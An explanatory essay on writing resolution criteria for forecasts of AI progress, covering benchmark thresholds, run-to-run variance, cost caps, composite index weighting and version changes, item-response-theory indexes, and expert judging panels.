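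That change added only about half a point to scores, but it mattered more for Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, where a model has to reach "the human baseline". Under the old rules, the baseline was 100%, which was also the maximum. One trader finished a game in 469 actions, fewer than the baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because a few slow levels pulled the result down. Even under the new rules, "the human baseline" is hard to apply, and a numerical threshold would have been much safer. Astra's best score was 99.9%, just short of 100%, but ARC Prize says the model surpassed human parity in action efficiency, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

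#### Attempts and tools

The number of attempts needs a rule because scores vary from run to run. Suppose a model averages 59%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the threshold is 60%. A single run has about a 31% chance of reaching it. If the best of five runs counts, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.31)^5 ≈ 0.84

The model is the same in both cases. ARC Prize uses a single run and doesn't average, so a close result partly reflects luck.

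"Attempts" can also mean tries at each problem. A model with a 40% chance of solving any given problem will average 40% with one try. If it gets two independent tries and only one has to be correct, it will average 64%.

Tools can turn a test of reasoning into a test of programming. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web. In a separate experiment, it let Astra run code, and the model wrote search algorithms, planners and small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

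#### Cost

A cost limit can by itself determine how a question resolves. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set on ARC-AGI-Pub?* concerned an earlier version of the benchmark and set a limit of roughly $10,000. Its option for 1 January 2025 resolved No. A trader commented that OpenAI's o3 model had passed 85%, but at a cost well above the limit. The creator had said from the start that it was unclear how to treat private models without a known price.

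Copying the official spending limit doesn't necessarily help. ARC Prize's testing policy caps evaluations at $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded that, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A question with the same cap would exclude every score in the table above. Traders can also overlook a limit that comes with the source. On another Manifold market, about the "top score" on ARC-AGI-2, traders worked out in the comments that it appeared to cover only open-source entries that spent no more than $50 on computing.

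#### Who runs the test

A benchmark may have more than one official-looking page. For Humanity's Last Exam, Kalshi uses a Center for AI Safety (CAIS) website, while Polymarket uses Scale AI's leaderboard, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI GPT score at least 35 on Humanity's Last Exam*. A model may appear on only one of these pages.

Developers usually publish scores first, but their figures are a poor resolution source. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch page for Astra. At 2:23 p.m., the page listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4. By 5:17 p.m. the figure was 78%, and later it was 83%. A question with a threshold of 80% would have gone from Yes to No and back to Yes. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and The Next Web notes that the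 higher figure came from an effort level that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run.

Accepting only independent results is safer, though it can delay or prevent a Yes. ARC Prize chooses which models to verify and generally requires commercial providers to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, so a small company's record score might never count. It allows itself up to 30 days after a model's release to publish a score. If a model comes out on 20 December and the deadline is 31 December, the criteria need to state whether a score published in January counts.

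### Setting the threshold

A threshold needs headroom above the current record, but the right amount is hard to guess. FrontierMath's record went from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release, when OpenAI announced o3. A question about whether any model would reach 20% within a year would have been interesting for only a few weeks.

Scores on a fixed test also have a practical upper limit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, some of which have faulty tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* counts every problem that at least one model has solved in Epoch's own runs and gets 87% of the set. At that point, a single model would have had to beat the combined total of all the models to reach a threshold of 90%.

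The simplest remedy is to use several thresholds. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question about Humanity's Last Exam, uses seven score bands and resolves from a named column on the CAIS dashboard, read at about 5:00 p.m. Eastern Time. In one snapshot, forecasters gave a 34% chance to a score from 50% up to 55%, 45% to one from 55% up to 65%, 21% to one from 65% up to 75%, and 0% to the other four bands.

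Adding the bands from the top gives a 66% chance of a score of at least 55% and a 21% chance of at least 65%. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the median forecast is a score of about 58.6%. The forecast would have been 100% for a single yes-or-no question about reaching 50% and 0% for one about reaching 75%, so neither question would have shown where between those two scores the forecasters expected the record to be.

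Forecasters can also give a number directly. For Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 forecasters had a median of 24, with half of the probability between 22 and 26.7. They put 8.7% above 30, the top of the range, which was possible because the upper bound was open. Metaculus recommends an open bound if there is even a small chance of a result outside the range, but warns against making the range wider than necessary.

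Numeric answers are also less sensitive to small errors and late corrections. After publishing its review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI changed the year's top result on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%. That correction would have reversed the answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 70%. The median numeric forecast, 60%, was too low by about 6 points before the correction and about 13 after it. Markets that pay a fixed sum still need yes-or-no contracts, but they can offer them at several thresholds.

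### How such forecasts have turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the MATH result came out on the day of the deadline.

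Forecasters did much better in a later survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public. As Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Respondents predicted scores for the end of 2025, and some added ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's review, with starting scores that include o3. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, a score of 1 is the level of human experts.

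| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The same people forecast revenue poorly. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their intervals contained that figure. One respondent, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly forecast benchmark scores somewhat too high and revenue much too low. The 2026 edition of the survey again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

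The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large US government forecasting tournament. On the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, the panel's median expert forecast a score of 14%, but a model has scored 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concludes that the median expert is probably substantially underestimating progress.

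The 2021 contest and the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast underestimated progress, but the AI Digest survey mostly didn't. Its median was too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, so these results don't support a general rule that forecasters expect too little. The survey's respondents were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may have been accurate because they expected fast progress and the year was fast. Five benchmarks in one year are also weak evidence about skill, because the same new models pushed up all five scores.

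Some of the errors came from the questions. A deadline one day earlier would have excluded the MATH result of 50.3%, so part of the forecasters' error in 2021 depended on when that result was published. The RE-Bench result came from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. On Cybench, many respondents forecast low scores because they expected companies to avoid publishing high ones.

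Even on FrontierMath, where forecasters got the final score almost right, they underestimated the progress. They expected a gain of 16 points from a starting score of about 24%, which came from OpenAI's own test of o3. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was about 18.7%, so the gain on Epoch's tests was 22 points.

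## Settling it by an index of many tests

A question that names one benchmark inherits all of that benchmark's weaknesses. A composite index combines many tests, so a flaw in any one of them has less effect on the result. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, no test has more than 15% of the weight. If a developer tunes a model for one of the tests weighted at 10% and gains ten points on it, the overall score rises by only one point.

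The publisher can also replace a test that has become too easy, and a question that names the index will still have a resolution source. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the leading models had saturated it.

An index also comes closer to the general meaning of "best" than a single test does. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the Intelligence Index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, though mainly in English text. The company tests images, speech and other languages separately.

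How much these advantages matter depends on how the publisher combines many results into one number. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average, while Epoch AI estimates a single underlying ability for each model from all the results at once.

### A weighted average

Version 5 has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%. The table compares its weights with those that Artificial Analysis gave for v4.3 in September. The last column shows which tests in v5 have private questions or answers.

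| Test | What the model has to do | v4.3 | v5 | Private in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects over several simulated weeks | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Tasks based on long professional documents | 10% | 5% | No |
| GDPval-AA | Professional knowledge work | 10% | – | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | 15% | Yes |
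| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through a command line | 10% | 10% | No |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research through a command line | – | 15% | No |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10%, harder subset | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | 15% | 15%, revised | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond | No |
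| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – | – |

To score a model, Artificial Analysis multiplies its result on each test by that test's weight and adds the products. AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs and produces an Elo rating, not a percentage, so the company first converts the rating by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812, the highest on that test, becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index score.

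Artificial Analysis freezes this rating for the index when it adds the model, so models added later don't change an older model's score. This makes the index more stable than Arena, where new votes keep changing every rating. But the index still depends on the choice of divisor, as it does on the choice of a 15% weight. With the current divisor of 2,000, a lead of 200 Elo points is worth 1.5 points on the index, and with a divisor of 1,000 it would be worth 3.

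### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose an index has two tests. Model X scores 80 and 40, and model Y scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, X wins 60 to 59. If the first test counts for 40% and the second for 60%, Y wins 58.8 to 56. The order changes once the first test's weight falls below about 47%, so a publisher could reverse the ranking with an adjustment that few readers would notice.

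AA-Omniscience shows the same effect with real models, since whether Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 depends on how much a wrong answer counts. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5. But it also gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, against 63.6% for Fable 5. The two changes cancel out in AA-Omniscience's own score, but the Intelligence Index weights accuracy at 10% and avoiding wrong guesses at 5%, so Fable 5.1 gains 0.18 points for the first and loses 0.45 for the second.

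Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in v5 also depends on the weights. In Artificial Analysis's results, Opus scored four points higher than Astra on HLE-Diamond and four points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the company had moved HLE-Diamond's 10% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus's overall lead would have shrunk by 0.8 points, to almost nothing. The HLE-Diamond score also depends on weighting, since half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The two models tied at 78% on reasoning, so Opus's lead on HLE-Diamond came entirely from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% to Astra's 50%.

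A one-point lead may also be due to chance. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and each model attempts them three times. If those 210 attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a score of 59% would have a standard error of 3.4 points, or 0.5 points on the index. Including similar estimates for FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt and HLE-Diamond raises the index's standard error to about 0.8 points for one model and 1.1 for the gap between two. The true figures are probably lower, since a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Even so, Artificial Analysis (2026) called Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 "effectively tied" when Opus 5 led by 61 to 60 in July.

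#### Why no set of weights is neutral

Suppose three tests rank models A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three tests place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so going by the majority can't produce a ranking in this case. Economists have long studied a similar problem in elections.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order and also meet three modest conditions. The result must put A above B whenever every test does. The order of A and B must not depend on where the tests place C. No single test may determine the result regardless of the others.

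A weighted average avoids the theorem because it uses the size of each score as well as the order. But whoever chooses the weights has to decide how many points in physics are worth one point in coding.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which surveys this literature, credits Zhang and Hardt (2024) with identifying a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. If all nine tests ranked the models in the same order, no change of weights could alter the winner, but eight of the tests would add nothing to the ranking. The more the tests disagree, the more each one contributes, and the more the winner depends on which tests the publisher includes. Six models lead at least one test in v5, so the index is diverse, and the answer to a question about first place is therefore somewhat unstable.

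### One scale of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no table of weights. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, applies this method to AI. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, it should score 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 88% on one with a slope of 2. Arena's formula has the same form, with a second model in place of the benchmark.

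The curve flattens towards both ends, which is how the method handles saturation. With a slope of 1, two models half a unit below and half a unit above a test's difficulty should score 38% and 62%, while two models three and four units above it should score 95% and 98%. An easy test is therefore little help in telling which of two strong models is better, but it can stay in the data because it still separates weaker ones.

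#### Comparing models that took different tests

An index can compare two models that have no test in common if a third model took both of their tests. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model M scored 50% on an old test and 27% on a new one. The old test's difficulty then equals M's ability, and the new test is one unit harder. Model A took only the old test and scored 73%, while model B took only the new test and scored 50%. Both are therefore one unit above M in ability, so the index rates them equal.

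The same example shows why published scores change later. If someone reruns M on the new test with a better harness and M scores 35%, the new test turns out to be only about 0.6 units harder than the old one. B's estimated ability falls by about 0.4 units, and A now ranks above B, although neither A nor B has taken another test. The real index has many such links, so a single result usually matters less. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, earlier scores can still shift by a few points when Epoch refits it.

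The links are only as good as the results behind them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's blog post about the paper, the researchers call their work "just an early attempt" and list making benchmark scores more comparable as future work. The choice of tests also affects the ranking. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch's data cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. If Epoch added many more mathematics tests, a model strong in mathematics would probably rise.

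#### What a threshold on this scale means

The index has arbitrary units and no maximum score. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that it may revisit these two points. To reach 170, a model would have to be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Writing a question about reaching 170 by some date in those terms would protect it from a change of scale, but not from a refit that moves the models relative to each other.

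Researchers can deal with refits by freezing the data. *Frontier Lag* uses a copy of the index from April 2026 and releases the underlying benchmark results so that others can build alternative indexes. A forecasting question can't use a copy from the day it opens, because the answer depends on models that copy lacks. It can instead specify that the version on the site at the deadline counts, and that someone saves a copy then.

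*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes ADeLe, a method that avoids refits by rating the difficulty of each test question directly, so adding new models doesn't change the scores of old ones. But it scores models on 18 separate scales. A forecasting question about the best model overall would need weights to combine them, which brings back the problem of models X and Y.

### What a new version does to an open question

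When Artificial Analysis replaces a test in its weighted average, it changes what the number means. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced three tests with three others. The top score fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The company's changelog lists nine versions from January to November 2026, four of them introduced in September. In 2025, version 2.1 was current for one day.

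The change on 27 October was unusually large, as the table of weights shows. Only 35% of the weight in v5 falls on tests that v4.3 used in the same form. The share with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%.

Some revisions deliberately made the tests harder. For CritPt, the index now counts only 40 of 70 physics problems, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. This creates room for future progress, but scores on the new subset aren't comparable with scores on the old test.

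#### Why the open-weights gap grew

The gap between the leader and open models grew from 3 points in v4.3 to 12 in v5. The v5 gap is between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The announcement gives no v4.3 score for Kimi, which Moonshot had launched four days earlier, so the comparison doesn't show how many points Kimi itself lost.

Multiplying the difference on each test by its weight shows where the 12 points come from. IT之家 (2026) gives Kimi's FrontierCode score, and the other figures come from Artificial Analysis.

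| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt, harder subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

Together these tests account for about 11.5 points. On the other five, the two models' advantages nearly cancel out, and Kimi's 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the highest score of any model.

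IT之家 argues that private tests removed gains open models had made by optimising for public questions. This can explain only part of the gap, because two public tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for more than half of it. But Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index, so developers have had little time to train for it. The two tests added in v5 also account for more than half of the gap, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as whether they are private.

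#### Seven changes and seven questions

The next table uses invented questions to illustrate real changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores with the August grading update, and Opus 5 remained in first place.

| Change in 2026 | A question open at the time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January: v4.0 cuts the top score from 73 to 50 or below | Will any model reach 75 by the end of March? | A Yes goes from close to very unlikely |
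| 6 August: v4.1.1 has new graders, and Opus 5 stands at 63 after 61 in July | Will any model reach 62 by 31 August? | Resolves Yes without a new model |
| September: v4.2 and v4.3 have harder tests, and Opus 5 drops to 51 | Will Opus 5 score at least 60 on 30 September? | Changes from Yes to No |
| 27 October: v5 widens the open-weights gap from 3 points to 12 | Will an open-weights model be within 5 points of the leader on 31 October? | Changes from Yes to No |
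| 28 October: Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 59 | Which company will lead on 31 October? | Changes from Anthropic to Google |
| November: v5.0.1 regrades every model on CritPt | Which of two models a point apart will lead? | Can change if their CritPt scores move ten points relative to each other |
| Mid-November: Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 | Which company will lead on 30 November? | Changes from Google to Anthropic |

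Only the changes on 28 October and in mid-November came from new models. Carbon's score is Google's own claim, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, but PYMNTS later described Fable 5.2 as overtaking Carbon on the index. A bet on Google for the end of October would therefore probably have won, although it would have lost on the index's table of 27 October, four days earlier.

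A new version of the index causes fewer problems for questions about which model will rank first than for questions about whether a model will reach a given score, because the new version applies to all the leading models at once. It may change which model ranks first, but some model still will. A question about a score can specify the old version, but that keeps the threshold meaningful only if Artificial Analysis continues to run the old tests on new models. If it doesn't, the question can't resolve Yes, however good those models are.

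Resolution criteria also need to give the index's full name, because Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for coding agents, cybersecurity, law, engineering and other fields, and several of them combine the same tests in different ways. Category scores can also mislead. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka shows a profile of category scores beside each model's official total and warns readers not to reconstruct the total from the profile.

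### Which setting of a model counts

Effort settings affect scores more in v5 than in v4.3. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's highest and lowest scores grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20.

The effort setting can determine whether there is a single leader. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 still led the Intelligence Index at maximum effort. At the next setting down, "xhigh", the top models were tied at 62. A market that counts each company's best result would resolve to Anthropic, while one that excludes maximum effort because hardly anyone would pay for it would need its tie-break rule.

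A model's score on an index can include work done by another model. Anthropic's safety filters block some requests to Claude Fable 5, and testers can then either count a failure or pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which handled about 8% of the index's tasks.

In July, Fable 5 scored 60 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the tasks it handled for Fable 5 as on the rest, and those tasks had average weight, it contributed about 4.5 of Fable 5's 60 points. Counting those tasks as failures would have put Fable 5 at about 55.5, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57. Artificial Analysis labels results that include another model's answers "with fallback", so a question writer can include or exclude them by name.

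### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, alongside v5 to deal with the breaks between versions. It uses item response theory to place major language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. IT之家 reports that its design follows Epoch's index. The Intelligence Index remains the company's main measure of the current frontier.

Globaia's chart shows why some users need the second kind of index. The site had used the Intelligence Index to show the race between companies since 2023. Version 5 rescored only the newest models, so in November Globaia switched to Epoch's index. A question that compares a future model with one from 2024 would have the same problem if the older model had no v5 score.

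Artificial Analysis describes the new scale as one that "stays consistent over time". That gives a forecasting question less stability than it suggests, because individual scores can change even if the scale keeps its meaning, as model B's did when someone retested model M. Artificial Analysis could prevent some of these changes by fixing the difficulty of old tests, but then an early error in a difficulty estimate would stay in the index. The Progress Index chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* also builds in a choice of setting, since it shows each model at its highest-scoring effort level.

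The Progress Index is therefore better suited to questions such as whether progress will be faster in 2027 than in 2026, where a shift of a point or two would rarely change the answer. The Intelligence Index is safer for a monthly contract on first place, because a model's score normally doesn't change until the next version of the index.

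## Settling it by expert judges or by results outside tests

Rankings, benchmarks and indexes measure how well a model answers prompts or completes test tasks. People who ask about AI progress usually want to know whether AI can do valuable work, and a model can pass any of these tests without being able to do such work. Even ARC Prize didn't treat Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

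AI can also have an ability that nobody has demonstrated on the listed test. Suppose someone in 2000 had asked whether, by 2020, an AI would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. In their 2019 guide to question writing, Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber argued that DeepMind's AlphaZero method could very plausibly do this but nobody had bothered to try. Taken literally, the question would resolve No, although the technology existed.

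Critics of benchmarks would therefore have experts weigh all the evidence, including evidence the question writer didn't foresee, or look at what AI achieves outside tests.

### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

Lagerros and Goldhaber set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to resolve questions of this kind for any forecasting project. They wanted at least five members at first and possibly 20 or more later. Members needed a technical background in AI, at PhD-student level or above, and some understanding of forecasting. They were to come from different organisations and research fields and vote on a batch of questions about once a quarter. A simple majority would decide each question, and members wouldn't have to give reasons.

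The Council would rule on what a lab could have built if it had tried, as in the Othello example. It would also compare results from different benchmarks, decide whether a term such as "hard-coded domain knowledge" applied to a system, and judge how plausible a line of research looked.

One sample question was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. The exam came from a 2019 DeepMind paper, and any one of three conditions was enough for a Yes:

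- There is a credible report of such a score.
- The Council judges it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
- A model achieves a result on another benchmark that the Council judges, with 95% confidence, to be "equally impressive".

The last condition keeps the question useful if researchers abandon the original exam. The 95% threshold prevents a Yes based on a generous guess, but a council that is 90% sure has to answer No.

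The wording doesn't specify whose confidence counts. Suppose four of seven members are 96% sure and the other three are 10% sure. If each member votes Yes only when at least 95% sure, the majority votes Yes. If the members average their probabilities, they get 59%, and the answer is No.

Judging is also slow. The organisers expected each member to spend five to nine hours on a batch, or 25 to 45 hours in total for a council of five, whereas Metaculus wants its staff to resolve a question in about 15 minutes. Parallel, Lagerros and Goldhaber's company, promised only to reply within a week on whether the Council could take a question submitted through its form, *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*.

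The idea continued after that project's first questions. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that otherwise have no resolution source. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions so that such a council could resolve them, but notes that this helps only if a council is willing to do the work.

### AGI by majority vote

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much larger group of judges, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

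The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. A benchmark for this definition would have to cover hundreds of occupations, which is a strong argument for using judges.

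The median expert put the probability of such a majority at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians may come from different experts.

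A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The human standard is higher, but this definition has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. A panelist could reasonably say that AGI exists under one definition but not the other.

The panel may not last long enough to give an answer. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey, but the AGI question could stay open until 2100. Someone would have to decide who votes after the survey ends.

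### Predicting the judges as well as the world

A forecaster who predicts the panel's verdict has to estimate whether AGI will exist and also whether the panel will recognise it:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(agrees | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(agrees | no AGI)

The next table shows three invented forecasters who would all answer 80%.

| What the forecaster expects of the panel | P(AGI) | P(agrees, if AGI) | P(agrees, if no AGI) |
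|---|---|---|---|
| It is slow to accept AGI | 100% | 80% | – |
| It is always right | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| It is easily impressed | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Their beliefs about AGI differ by 40 points, but the question records the same answer for each of them.

Answers are even harder to interpret if the question is about the panel's vote share. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which rules out a majority, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute corrected its wording after readers, including the forum writer titotal, pointed out the error.

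Members of the institute's team defend asking about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas a vote gives a result the institute can use to score forecasts. This is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer is not a direct estimate of AI progress.

Some forecasters may also be better at predicting a particular judge. Several people involved in the Council tested this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking factual claims in books. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about claims on the Industrial Revolution, and she then checked a random sample. People recruited through forecasting platforms and events close to the effective altruism movement did about as well as someone who gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 70% chance, while online crowdworkers did about as badly as someone who gives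 it 5%. The experiment was too small to tell whether the first group was more skilled or knew better how Van Nostrand thinks. She also saw some of the forecasters' comments before she gave her verdicts, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were predicting.

Forecasters may even have to ignore what they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a game in which two players earn a reward for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species. Similarly, a forecaster who finds an obscure flaw in a famous AI result should disregard it if the judges are unlikely to hear of it.

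Large groups are less likely to miss relevant information. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) consider a team of 50 people who each have an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For a council of five, the same calculation gives 59%. A small council could reduce this risk by letting forecasters submit evidence before the vote.

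### Making judges easier to predict

A question writer can start by publishing the question's intent, with examples of what should and shouldn't count, so that judges and forecasters have the same starting point. Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) offers standard definitions with version numbers, so that a later edit doesn't change the meaning of an open question. Its entry for "automatable" lists elevator operators as an example for 2019, and ambulance drivers and epidemiologists as non-examples.

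Naming the judges lets forecasters study the judges' past statements. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same years. Bostrom has published enough for forecasters to form a view of his standards, but a question with one judge depends entirely on how that person applies them. A question that runs to 2100 also needs a substitute judge.

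The choice of judge can strongly affect how a question resolves. PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* reports a discussion in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang said "We are already there". Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, saw a lasting and critical role for human intelligence. A question with Huang as its only judge might already have resolved Yes.

Organisers can also check in advance whether the judges agree, by having them rule separately on past cases. These cases need to include plenty of both Yes and No answers, because two judges who each say No at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases without sharing a standard. Even real agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time, but a vote won't correct the error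 if the same impressive demonstration misleads all of them.

### What an experiment on prediction found

Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast well when their reward depends on other people's forecasts. According to Lehmann, 1,284 online participants completed ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to be rewarded for matching the actual outcomes, to be rewarded for matching superforecasters' predictions, or to receive no reward for accuracy. Karger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two rewarded groups, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

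The result suggests that forecasters will still try to find the truth when human judgement decides their score. But Lehmann points out that participants may have treated the superforecasters' predictions as a close substitute for the truth. An AI panel with known biases would give forecasters more reason to predict the panel's judgements instead. The experiment didn't compare judges with benchmarks on AI questions or measure how often judges agree about AI, so it can't show which approach is better for those questions.

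Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and finds the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He considers it better to score people against the truth when it is available. This favours measurable results over judges, provided that the results measure the right thing.

### Revenue, adoption and accepted work

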